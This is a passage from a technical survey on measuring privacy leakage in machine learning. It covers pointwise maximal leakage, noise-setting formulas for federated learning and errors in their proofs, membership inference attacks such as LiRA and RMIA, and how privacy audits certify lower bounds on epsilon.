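*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) introduced a measure that keeps only the upward side of ξ. For a release w, it is the largest log-ratio of any candidate:

ℓ(w) = max over d of ln( f(d|w) / f(d) ).

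The measure also bounds what an attacker can gain from seeing w. Whether the attacker wants to guess the record, guess some fact about it, or maximize any other non-negative reward, seeing w can multiply their best expected reward by at most e^ℓ(w). At least one such reward reaches this bound.

An average over releases, such as Bayes' capacity, can hide a rare release that leaks a lot. Suppose a procedure publishes one of 1,000 equally probable records once in 1,000 releases and otherwise publishes nothing. Its Bayes' capacity is 2.0, with a logarithm of 0.69, but the leakage of a release that contains the record is 6.9. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (2025) gives this weakness of averages as the main reason for measuring each release separately.

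Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues explain the downward side similarly, with an attacker who wants to avoid mistakes. In the one-bit survey, a response cuts the chance of a wrong guess by a factor of 2, and the natural logarithm of 2 gives the survey's ξ of 0.69. ξ therefore covers both kinds of attacker, while pointwise maximal leakage does not cover the one who wants to avoid mistakes.

An upward limit sometimes implies a downward one, because the posteriors must add up to 1. If the other candidates' probabilities cannot rise much, d's cannot fall much. But this works only if the upward limit is below ln(1/(1 − p)), where p is the prior of the rarest candidate. That threshold is 0.69 for two equally probable candidates and 0.00002 for 50,000, so in practice an upward limit does not restrict how far a photograph's probability can fall.

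This can be an advantage. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) compares two procedures for a secret with four possible values. The first publishes one of four outputs, each of which rules out one value and leaves the other three equally likely. The second publishes the secret itself. Both have an infinite ξ and satisfy no finite level of local differential privacy. But under a uniform prior, the pointwise maximal leakage is ln(4/3) = 0.29 for the first and ln 4 = 1.39 for the second, which better reflects how much each reveals about the secret.

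Their guarantee covers every prior that gives each candidate at least some minimum probability c. For the first procedure and c = 0.1, the leakage is at most 1.20. With c = 0, the guarantee becomes local differential privacy. With a larger c, they show that some statistical tasks need no more data than they would without privacy. But the guarantee then depends on an assumption about the data, and with 50,000 candidates c cannot exceed 1 in 50,000.

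A small enough leakage limit also implies a local differential privacy guarantee, though a loose one. For the one-bit survey with c = 0.1, the leakage limit is 0.92, which the paper's formula converts to ε = 1.39, compared with the true value of 1.10.

With Gaussian noise, a strict limit on pointwise maximal leakage is still useless, even though it is finite in the example with 0 and 1. A large output makes the attacker nearly certain that the secret is 1, so the leakage approaches ln 2, the same as publishing the secret. The limit therefore has to allow exceptions with a small probability.

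A leakage limit that allows those exceptions can fail once someone processes the output further, even without looking at the secret. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) describes a release whose leakage is at most ln(10/9) ≈ 0.11, except with probability 0.1. After processing, the output has two equally probable values, each with a leakage of ln(6/5) ≈ 0.18, so it always exceeds the limit. The processing reveals nothing new, but it spreads the leakage of a rare output over common ones. An (ε, δ) differential privacy guarantee still holds after such processing, which is one reason to prefer it for a model that other people will modify after its release.

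### Tests and proofs in official guidance

European regulators accept both kinds of evidence. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, advises them to treat an AI model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. The Board tells regulators to consider whether the developer used techniques such as differential privacy and how the model performed in tests against attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. It warns that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested. An estimate based on gradient inversion would have the same limitation, whereas a differential privacy proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided the software implements the procedure correctly.

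## What happens when the estimate is used to set the amount of noise?

Zhang's group built the estimator to help clients decide how much noise to add to an update before sending it. More noise hides more but makes the model less accurate, so a client wants the least noise that keeps leakage within a budget. Zhang, Kang and colleagues give a formula that converts ξ̂ into an amount of noise. A larger ξ̂ results in less noise, so a client that overestimates its worst-case leakage gets weaker protection.

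### From ξ to a noise variance

The budget applies to average Bayesian privacy, the distance between the attacker's prior and averaged posterior. The formula uses two constants, both of which describe the release without protection. C1 is this distance for unprotected updates, averaged over the clients. C2 comes from the largest ξ of any client:

C2 = (e^2ξ − 1) / 2.

Protection changes the distribution of the updates that a client sends. The distortion, TV, is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after protection, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1. Zhang, Kang and colleagues then measure leakage as

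2·C1 − C2·TV.

The client chooses a budget b, sets this measure equal to b and solves for the amount of noise. For Gaussian noise, they use a lower limit on the distortion:

TV ≥ (1/100) × min{ 1, v × √(Σ 1/σᵢ⁴) }.

Here v is the variance of the noise added to each parameter, σᵢ² is the variance that parameter i already has because training is random, and the sum runs over all m parameters. The prescribed noise variance is therefore

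v* = 100 × (2·C1 − b) / ( C2 × √(Σ 1/σᵢ⁴) ).

For example, suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, each with a variance of 1 before protection, so the square root is 100. If C1 = 0.30 and b = 0.58, then v* = 0.02/C2:

| Estimated ξ | C2 | Prescribed noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.19 | 0.0063 |
| 1.5 | 9.54 | 0.0021 |
| 2 | 26.8 | 0.00075 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.00010 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 0 |

Raising the estimate from 1 to 1.5 cuts the noise variance to about a third, and raising it from 2 to 3 cuts the variance to about an eighth. The last row applies whenever the attack fails to recover some record, in which case the formula gives zero noise. Since C2 uses the largest ξ of any client, one such record would remove the noise for every client.

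If the estimate is too low, the formula can return a variance that does not guarantee the budget. The lower limit on TV never exceeds 1/100, so the guaranteed reduction in the measure from adding noise is at most C2/100. If the estimate were 0.5, this would be 0.0086, but the example needs a reduction of 0.02. The formula would still return a variance of 0.023. An appendix therefore adds the condition that 100 × (2·C1 − b) must not exceed C2.

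The same pattern appears with compression, in which a client sends each parameter with some probability and replaces the rest with zeros. In the example, the compression formula has the client send each parameter with probability 99.4 percent when ξ̂ = 1 and 99.8 percent when ξ̂ = 1.5. The printed formulas for encryption and secret sharing do give more protection when ξ̂ is larger, but only because a "1 −" was mistakenly dropped from both in the algebra used to solve for the protection setting.

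### Why a larger leak leads to less noise

C2·TV is the furthest that protection could move the attacker's averaged posterior. If ξ is large, the attacker's beliefs may depend strongly on the update, so distorting the update could change them a lot. Before protection, the averaged posterior lies at distance C1 from the prior. After protection, the distance must lie between

C1 − C2·TV and C1 + C2·TV.

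The lower end is the main result of *No Free Lunch Theorem for Security and Utility in Federated Learning*. It describes the best case, in which noise moves the posterior straight toward the prior by the greatest possible amount. The client therefore cannot meet the budget if the distortion, TV, is below (C1 − b)/C2, but distortion at or above that level may not be enough.

A guarantee needs the upper bound, which rises with the amount of noise. The measure 2·C1 − C2·TV is also meant to be an upper bound, but it subtracts the TV term, as the lower bound does. It therefore treats the largest effect that noise could have as certain. A larger ξ then makes each unit of noise look more effective, so the formula gives a smaller amount of noise.

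Zhang, Kang and colleagues argue that distortion should reduce leakage when the unprotected release leaks a lot. This is plausible, but C2 gives only the maximum rate at which leakage could fall.

### The gap in the proof

The paper gives two forms of its upper bound on leakage, and they disagree when C2·TV, written x here, is between 0.75·C1 and C1. The first form is the larger of 2·C1 − x and 3x − C1. The second is 2·C1 − x when x ≤ C1, and 3x − C1 when x ≥ C1. The two expressions are equal at x = 0.75·C1, but the second form switches between them at x = C1, where its two cases give different answers, C1 and 2·C1.

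The proof in the appendix starts from the valid bound C1 + x. When x ≤ C1, it replaces this with 2·C1 − x. But that expression is at least as large as C1 + x only when x ≤ C1/2. The other replacement, 3x − C1, is valid when x ≥ C1. Neither printed form therefore follows from the proof when x is between C1/2 and C1. In multiples of C1, the bounds are:

| x | Valid bound, C1 + x | First printed form | Second printed form |
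|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Both forms can fail. Suppose people answer the one-bit survey truthfully 51 percent of the time, a badly designed protection changes 1.1 percent of the "no" responses to "yes", and the attacker interprets responses as before, as the paper's definition assumes. For a person whose true answer is yes, x is 0.79·C1 and leakage rises to 1.54·C1, which exceeds the maximum of 1.36·C1 under the first form and 1.21·C1 under the second.

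Even if the second form were correct, it would not help a client choose its noise. The measure 2·C1 − x applies only when x ≤ C1, and in that range it is at least C1, the leakage without any protection. A client could therefore use it only to confirm budgets that it already meets without noise. In the example, the budget was 0.58 and the unprotected leakage was 0.30. For the measure to fall below C1, x would have to be greater than C1, but in that range the paper's bound is 3x − C1, which exceeds 2·C1.

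A client could also leave the valid range without noticing, because the lower limit on TV is very loose. With 10,000 parameters and a noise variance of 0.0063, the limit is 0.006, but the actual TV is about 0.18. This makes x about 0.56, well above C1 = 0.30. The applicable bound is then 1.38, which is uninformative because this measure of leakage cannot exceed 0.83.

### The published error analysis

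Zhang, Kang and colleagues treat C2 as known in their error theorems, although it depends exponentially on ξ̂. Zhang, Fei and Chen use the same measure and make the same assumption in their 2024 paper.

The guarantee for C1 is also weak. If every estimated success rate is within 10 percent of its true value, the theorem limits the error in C1 to 0.46, which is larger than C1 itself in the example. The leakage measure contains 2·C1, so the limit on its error is twice this, or 0.92, which is again above the largest possible leakage. The proof incorrectly multiplies by 3/2 instead of 2 and gets 0.69. Reducing the errors in the success rates to 1 percent would lower the 0.92 limit to 0.28, but would take about 100 times as many attempts.

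### How much distortion does a given ξ require?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues use ξ differently in their 2025 paper. They treat it as the level of privacy that the protected release must achieve, and ask how much distortion this requires. They measure distortion as the expected squared distance between the original and protected parameters, and conclude that it is always between two constant multiples of

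m / min(ξ, ξ²),

where m is again the number of parameters. Doubling the size of the model would double the distortion, and tightening ξ from 1 to 0.5 would quadruple it. The paper does not give the constants, so a client could not calculate an actual amount of noise from this result.

The estimate ξ̂ then replaces ξ in both bounds. The lower bound uses ξ̂ + ζ and the upper bound uses ξ̂ − ζ, where ζ is the limit on the sampling error. For ξ̂ = 1 and ζ = 0.11, the bounds are 0.90m and 1.26m, each multiplied by its unknown constant. But ζ reached 7.4 in an earlier example, and subtracting this from an estimate of 1 makes the upper bound negative, which is impossible for a squared distance.

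Another problem is that the theorem requires the ξ of the protected parameters, but the procedure estimates ξ by attacking an unprotected gradient. A client that put a large ξ̂ into the theorem would conclude that it needed little distortion, even though a large ξ̂ was supposed to show that its unprotected gradient leaked badly.

### The conflict with the unit sphere

The theorem assumes that the original and protected parameter vectors both lie on the unit sphere, meaning that each has length 1. Two such vectors are at most 2 apart, so their squared distance cannot exceed 4. But for 13,700 parameters and ξ = 1, the theorem requires a squared distance of 13,700 times a constant. A small enough constant could avoid the contradiction for one model, but the same constant has to work for every number of parameters m, so the required squared distance will exceed 4 for a large enough model.

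The theorem is also contradicted by a client that ignores its parameters and publishes a random point on the sphere. This release reveals nothing about the parameters, so it meets the privacy requirement for every ξ. Its expected squared distance from the original is 2 for any model with at least two parameters, but according to the theorem, the distance should grow without limit as the model grows or ξ shrinks.

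The mistake appears in the proof of the lower bound, which adapts an argument about estimating an average from n people's protected data. The proof sets a quantity proportional to the smaller of 1 and m/(n × min(ξ, ξ²)), but the conclusion changes "smaller" to "larger" and omits n. The proof of the upper bound also treats maximum Bayesian privacy at ξ as local differential privacy at ξ, although the paper's own lemma gives 2ξ. This second error changes the result by at most a constant factor.

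The result might hold if the assumptions were changed to let the protected vector have any length and to require it to be unbiased. Unbiased means that its average over the added randomness equals the original vector. This is useful in federated learning because the errors of many clients then tend to cancel when the server averages their updates.

The one-bit survey shows why an unbiased release has to lie off the unit sphere. In one dimension, the sphere is just two points, +1 for yes and −1 for no. If a person whose true answer is yes responds truthfully with probability 3/4, the average response is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. To make the average equal 1, the survey has to report +2 or −2 instead, which raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3.

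In higher dimensions, the reported values can grow with the number of parameters. *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018), the source of the argument that Zhang, Xu and colleagues adapt, describes an earlier method for vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. Its outputs can have entries as large as about

√m × (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1),

up to a constant factor. For 10,000 parameters and ε = ln 3, this is about 200. The paper proves that its own method for such vectors is also unbiased, and that its outputs can be smaller.

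Removing only the length condition would not be enough, because a client could publish a vector of zeros, which reveals nothing and is only a squared distance of 1 from the original. The upper bound would also have to apply to a well-designed procedure rather than to every private one, because any client can add more noise than it needs.

These changes would not fix the paper's later results, which use the distortion formula to bound how many search steps an attacker needs. For 13,700 parameters and ξ = 1, the paper uses a distance of about 117, although points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart. It also assumes that the noise added to each parameter lies between 0 and 1. Such noise can average zero only if it is always zero, so an unbiased release could not contain any noise.

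## How do membership tests use many trained models to score each record?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and only wants to know whether it was in the training set. This is less demanding than reconstruction, which requires rebuilding a record from a gradient, but it can still be harmful. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, learning that a patient's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Membership inference also suits repeated training, because a tester can train many models with a record and many without it and compare them.

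The simplest membership test calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The test was right about 60 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. But among the 1 percent of photographs with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, only 48 percent were members. Some photographs are so easy that any decent model classifies them correctly, so a very low loss mostly identifies easy photographs. A better test compares the model with other models on the same photograph.

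### The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA

Carlini and colleagues built such a test from reference models (also called shadow models), which the tester trains on known data. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes it as the primary benchmark for newer methods. It works as follows:

1. Train M reference models, each on a random half of a pool of records, so that every record is in exactly half of the training sets. With M = 256, each record has 128 models trained with it and 128 trained without it. The same 256 models serve for every record in the pool.
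2. Pick a record d. For each reference model, find q, the probability the model gives to d's correct label, and convert it to a logit, φ = ln( q / (1 − q) ).
3. Calculate the mean and variance of the logits from the models trained with d, and separately from those trained without it. Each pair defines a bell curve.
4. Calculate the target model's logit for d.
5. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that logit by the height of the "without" curve. This is the likelihood ratio, Λ.
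6. Call d a member if Λ exceeds a threshold.

The threshold sets the false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the test wrongly labels as members. The true-positive rate is the share of members that it finds. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test finds more members than a threshold on the likelihood ratio, for a given false-positive rate and given evidence. Ideally the evidence would be all the target's parameters, but nobody can write down their distribution, so LiRA reduces each model to one number. It uses the logit because the logit roughly follows a bell curve, whereas q clusters near 0 and 1.

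An "offline" version skips the models trained with d and measures only how unusually high the target's logit is compared with those of models trained without d. This helps an attacker who learns which records to test after training the reference models. With fewer than 64 models, Carlini and colleagues got better results by using one variance for all records than by estimating one for each.

### One record worked through

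Suppose that models trained without a certain photograph have a mean logit of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and models trained with it have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The result depends on the target's confidence in the correct label:

| Target's confidence q | Logit | Height of "with" curve | Height of "without" curve | Λ | Probability of membership, from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
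| 0.881 | 2 | 0.0044 | 0.266 | 0.017 | 1.6% |
| 0.953 | 3 | 0.054 | 0.213 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.993 | 5 | 0.399 | 0.036 | 11.1 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.054 | 0.0010 | 52.5 | 98% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If p is the prior probability of membership, then

posterior / prior = Λ / ( pΛ + 1 − p ).

For Λ = 11.1 and a prior of 50 percent, the log-ratio of posterior to prior is 0.61 for membership and −1.80 for non-membership. With a prior of 1 percent, the probability of membership rises to 10.1 percent, a log-ratio of 2.31. As the prior shrinks, the ratio of posterior to prior approaches Λ itself. If the bell curves are accurate, the same Λ gives the correct posterior for any prior, given the target's logit, unlike the success rate of a reconstruction attack.

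A separate summary describes how exposed the photograph is across all models. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen model trained with the record scores higher than one trained without it. For two bell curves it equals

Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²) ),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations with and without the record, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In this example the AUC is 0.95. A value of 0.5 would mean that the logit carries no information.

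### RMIA and its algebra

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, wanted a test that works with only a few reference models. Their robust membership inference attack, RMIA, compares d with many other records z from the same population. For each z, it asks how much more likely training was to produce the target model w with d in the training set than with z there instead. By Bayes' rule, f(w|d) is f(w) times the posterior-to-prior ratio of d, and the same holds for z. Nobody can compute f(w), but it cancels in the division, as in the conversion from ξ to local differential privacy. What remains is one record's posterior-to-prior ratio divided by the other's:

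f(w|d) / f(w|z) = [ f(d|w) / f(d) ] / [ f(z|w) / f(z) ].

RMIA then replaces both terms in each ratio with quantities that are easy to measure. It replaces f(d|w) with q, the target's confidence in d's correct label, and f(d) with the reference models' average q, where half of those models were trained with d. Neither quantity is an attacker's belief about d, since a model can be 99 percent sure that a photograph shows a dog without the photograph being 99 percent likely to have been in the training set. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also point out that the average differs from the prior over the data.

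The substitution also puts a low ceiling on the ratio, because q cannot exceed 1. For the photograph above, the average confidence over all reference models is about 0.90, so its ratio cannot exceed about 1.11, even though Λ reaches 52.5. Whether an 11 percent increase is large depends on how much the target's confidence rises for other records, which is why RMIA needs the comparison. For example:

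| Record | Target's confidence | Average over reference models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| z₁ | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| z₂ | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| z₃ | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 |

The final score is the fraction of comparison records for which d's ratio is at least γ times theirs. With γ = 1, d's ratio exceeds those of z₁ and z₂ but not z₃, so its score is 2/3. A real test would use thousands of comparison records. The score is then d's rank among them, and calling d a member when its ratio exceeds those of 99 percent of them gives an expected false-positive rate of 1 percent.

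LiRA estimates two means and two variances for every record, and a variance calculated from a few models is very unreliable. RMIA needs only one average per record. The comparison records show how much these averages vary, and adding more comparison records requires no extra training. An offline version averages over models trained without d and scales the result up to approximate the missing half, which would come from models trained with d.

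In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, offline RMIA had an AUC of 0.69 with one reference model and 0.72 with 127. LiRA's AUC rose from 0.64 with two models to 0.72 with 254. More models still helped RMIA make confident detections, raising its true-positive rate from 1.2 to 4.2 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues write that RMIA beats LiRA with any number of models, but later results contradict this. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) compared the two on a language model with 140 million parameters. RMIA had the higher AUC with four reference models (0.643 against 0.594), but LiRA was ahead with 64 (0.678 against 0.658). RMIA's score also has limited resolution, so with 10,000 comparison records, a tester cannot reliably set a false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000.

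### Counts and fitted curves

These tests and the reconstruction estimator of Zhang's group all train many models, but they measure different things:

| | Counting reconstructions | LiRA | RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The starting point of each search | Training subsets, initial parameters and batch order | The same, plus the choice of comparison records |
| What the attacker sees | A batch gradient and the updated parameters | The target's confidence in the correct label | The same |
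| What the attacker has already | No training records | The record, and similar data for training | The same |
| Ratio | Success rate divided by an assumed prior | Likelihood with the record divided by likelihood without it | One record's confidence ratio compared with another's |

The tester could also score membership by counting how many models trained with d, and how many trained without it, have a logit at least as high as the target's. In the worked example, suppose the target's logit is 7. About 3 of the 128 models trained with the photograph will reach 7. Only about 1 in 2,300 models trained without it will, so there is a 95 percent chance that none of the 128 models trained without it reach 7, which would make the counted ratio infinite. The fitted curves give a ratio of about 53.

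Carlini and colleagues note that an exact test by other researchers, which uses the observed losses directly, cannot be set to a false-positive rate below 1/M with M models, so 256 models are too few for a rate of 0.1 percent. By fitting bell curves instead, they matched an earlier method that did not fit curves, using 400 times fewer models.

The drawback is that the assumed shape determines the answer in the tails. Suppose that 1 in 200 models trained without the photograph reaches a logit of 7. The true ratio would then be below 5 instead of 53. But more than half the time, a tester who trained 128 models without the photograph would see none reach 7, and so would have no evidence of the error.

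A very high logit can even reverse the conclusion. If the target's logit for the photograph were 12 (a confidence of 0.999994), Λ would be 0.15, which counts as evidence against membership, even though such high confidence hardly suggests that the model never saw the photograph. This happens because the "without" curve is wider, so it is the higher of the two at logits this large.

The largest possible Λ gives no information about ξ because, as with Gaussian noise, two different bell curves always imply an infinite ξ, whatever the data.

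The estimated variances can also be too low. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that random halves of one fixed pool overlap heavily, so models trained on them vary less than models trained on fresh data. Sampling a fraction r of the pool multiplies the variance by roughly 1 − r, or one half when r = 1/2. If the variances in the worked example had been halved this way, correcting them would lower the AUC from 0.95 to 0.88, and Λ at a logit of 5 from 11.1 to 4.1.

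Jälkö and colleagues confirmed the inflation on medical images and census data. But some of the variation comes from initial parameters and batch order, which a small pool does not reduce, so the simple correction overshot on the census data. They did better by training at two sampling fractions and separating this variation from the rest. However, the smaller variance is correct for an attacker who has the whole pool and knows that the target was trained on a random half of it.

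### Why an average hides the most exposed records

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One determines with certainty whether 0.1 percent of people were in the training data and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05 percent of the time about each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously violates the privacy of one person in 1,000, while the second is practically useless. They therefore recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent.

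The true-positive rate is usually averaged over records. Jälkö and colleagues recount that in experiments from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), the average was 4 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, but the rate for a single record could reach 99.9 percent. An average of 4 percent could mean that every record has a small risk, or that the test almost always detects about one record in 25 and rarely detects the others.

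The most exposed records tend to be unusual. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images at a time to CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart the two curves were for each one. Photographs from a similar collection were somewhat easier to detect than CIFAR-10's own images, and photographs with random wrong labels were much easier. A model is unlikely to give a wrong label a high probability unless it was trained on that example.

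Measuring one record's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent takes thousands of models, so testers usually pool the scores of many records and apply one threshold to all of them. The shared threshold gives the right false-positive rate on average but not for each record. For example, a threshold of Λ = 10 would wrongly flag the photograph in the worked example for 2.6 percent of models trained without it. The same threshold would almost never flag a record whose two curves nearly coincide, because Λ then stays close to 1.

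Jälkö and colleagues rescale each record's logits so that the curve from models trained without that record has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One threshold then gives every record the same false-positive rate. They trained 4,096 models to measure the average true-positive rate directly at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Pooling without rescaling overestimated this average, while pooling with rescaling came close with as few as 64 models. An average cannot identify the worst record, so for that they suggest calculating each record's own AUC from the fitted curves. This probably needs fewer models but can miss leaks that occur in only a few training runs.

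### Fewer detections, but still informative ones

Better training reduces the number of records LiRA detects. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier tests attacked models that were unrealistically overconfident about their training data. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent was 10.3 percent with the original training method. Stronger regularization, which discourages a model from fitting individual records too closely, reduced it to 2.7 percent. Also using transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on a larger image collection, reduced it to 0.5 percent.

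They also made the attacker choose the threshold from reference models, without seeing the target's scores for known members. At an intended false-positive rate of 0.001 percent, and with a prior probability of membership of 1 percent, the averages over 256 targets were:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Members detected | Probability that a flagged record is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 3.99% | 95% |
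| Stronger regularization | 94.1% | 0.22% | 67% |
| Regularization and transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.08% | 49% |

Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that a flag is weak evidence about an individual, since about half of the flagged records in the last row are false alarms. The same row looks more worrying under a measure like ξ, because a flag still raised the probability of membership from 1 to 49 percent. That is a log-ratio of 3.9, compared with 4.6 for the original method, even though detections became almost 50 times rarer. The probability of membership after a flag varied widely between targets, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points in the last row.

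### Language models

For years, training reference models took too much compute for LiRA to be used on large language models. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues attacked a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 passes over its text, and identified 1.4 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* scaled the method up to models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on web text. In one experiment, the researchers trained 2,048 reference models for each model size (16 sets of 128), each on about 8.3 million text samples. Larger models were easier to attack when the amount of data was fixed.

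LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under practical conditions (one training pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size). More passes increased the leakage, and for a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Yet at very low false-positive rates, the attack sometimes found fewer members after more passes, so the AUC can rise while the number of confident detections falls.

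### How much does a record's score change between trainings?

The same researchers trained 127 target models of 302 million parameters on the same 500,000 or so samples, changing only the random seed that set the batch order. They attacked all 127 with one set of 128 reference models. The AUC averaged 0.752 and barely changed between targets, with a standard deviation of 0.007, but decisions about individual records varied widely. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, about 18.4 percent of members were flagged by between 52 and 75 of the 127 attacks, which is statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Under a looser criterion of roughly 35 to 92 flags, the share was 39.8 percent.

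One cause is the order of the training samples, which changes with the seed. Samples used late in training were easier to detect than those used early, which the model had partly forgotten.

Detection of such a record can vary from one model to the next and still be evidence of membership. In the worked example, a threshold at a logit of 5 flags the photograph in half of the models trained with it but in only 2.3 percent of the models trained without it, so a flag is 22 times as likely if the photograph was a member. The researchers argue that even a correct detection of such a record is not reliable evidence of membership, but that does not follow from the instability alone.

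The paper's results for non-members support this reading. Only about 0.03 percent of non-members had coin-flip decisions, so a record that half of the attacks flag is very likely to be a member. Detections would be uninformative only for records that the test also flags often when they are absent from the training data. Some of the unstable records may be like this, since the paper shows a member whose two curves overlap substantially.

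For a worst-case measure, instability is a reason to train more target models, because a record that looks safe in one may be exposed in the next. Image classifiers also show this instability. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, with 256 models each time, and listed every record that LiRA detected in at least one model at a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent. For two runs, about 50 percent of the records on either list were on both. Of the 4,833 records listed in at least one of the 12 runs, 367 (7.6 percent) were listed in all of them.

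The test is more consistent than that last figure suggests. The overlap between lists can only shrink as runs are added, and one detection among 128 models was enough to put a record on the list. Each list held about 1,500 of the 50,000 records, so 12 random lists that long would almost certainly share no records. The ranking of all records by how strongly their scores separated was much steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. Among records that made the top 1 percent in one run but missed it in another, about 90 percent were still in the top 6 percent.

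*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found similar variation in other attacks that train reference models. It defines an attack's coverage as the members that at least one run detects, and its stability as the members that every run detects. A tester looking for the worst leak needs the coverage, because an attacker only has to succeed against the one model that the client releases.

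## What bounds on leakage can repeated training certify?

The estimate ξ̂ can be larger or smaller than ξ, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on ξ. Other methods that train many models do give one-sided bounds on leakage with a known confidence level. Privacy audits give lower bounds on how much a training procedure leaks. PAC Privacy and Bayesian differential privacy give upper bounds, but only under assumptions about where the data come from.

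### From error rates to a lower bound on ε

A privacy audit needs a dataset and one extra record, often called a canary. The tester trains many models with the canary and many without it, then runs a membership test such as LiRA on each. The test's true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags a model trained with the canary, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a model trained without the canary.

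Differential privacy limits how much the canary can change the probability of any set of models, including the set that the test flags. So

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which gives ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR ).

The same argument for the models that the test does not flag gives

ε ≥ ln( (1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR) ).

Both inequalities hold, so the tester can use the larger bound. If a test flags 10 percent of models trained with the canary and 1 percent of the others, and δ is negligible, the bounds are 2.30 and 0.10. In the one-bit survey, an attacker who believes every response has a TPR of 3/4 and an FPR of 1/4. The bound is ln 3, which equals the survey's ε.

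These inequalities hold for every test, so a weak attack lowers the bound but cannot raise it above the true ε, whereas a failed reconstruction can make ξ̂ infinite. But a low bound may only mean that the tester chose a poor attack, dataset or canary. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that testers cannot always find the best combination.

### The ceiling set by the number of models

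The tester measures error rates on a finite number of models, so the observed rates could be lower than the true ones by chance. Most audits therefore use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are derived directly from the binomial distribution. For each kind of error, the tester finds the highest true rate that would produce as few errors as observed, or fewer, with a probability of at least 2.5 percent. Both limits hold together with at least 95 percent confidence.

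Suppose an attack makes no mistakes on 500 models with the canary and 500 without. The upper limit p on each error rate solves (1 − p)^500 = 0.025, so p = 0.00735. The certified bound is

ln( 0.99265 / 0.00735 ) = 4.9.

No attack can do better with that many models, even if the training procedure has no privacy protection and its true ε is infinite. One mistake of each kind would lower the bound to 4.5. The ceiling rises slowly:

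| Models with the canary, and again without it | Highest ε that a perfect attack certifies |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 1 million | 12.5 |

Certifying that ε is at least 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind and an attack that never fails.

The same experiment also certifies a lower bound on ξ, if d is whether the canary was in the training data and the attacker knows all the other records. If the prior probability of membership is 50 percent, it falls to at most 0.735 percent when the perfect test does not flag the model. That is a log-ratio of −4.2, so ξ is at least 4.2. The tester does not have to identify the worst model, because an average over a set of models cannot be more extreme than the most extreme model in it.

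Testers can raise the ceiling by assuming the shape of the relationship between the two error rates. Under Gaussian differential privacy, telling the two training sets apart is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart. The tester finds a lower bound on μ and converts it to ε. For the perfect attack on 500 models from each training set, μ is at least 4.88, which converts to an ε of about 32 for δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.9 without the assumption. The assumed shape fits private training with Gaussian noise well, but a tester checking for software errors cannot assume that it holds.

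### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

Many audits try every threshold for the membership test on the same scores and report the highest bound. This biases the bound upward, just as taking a maximum over records does.

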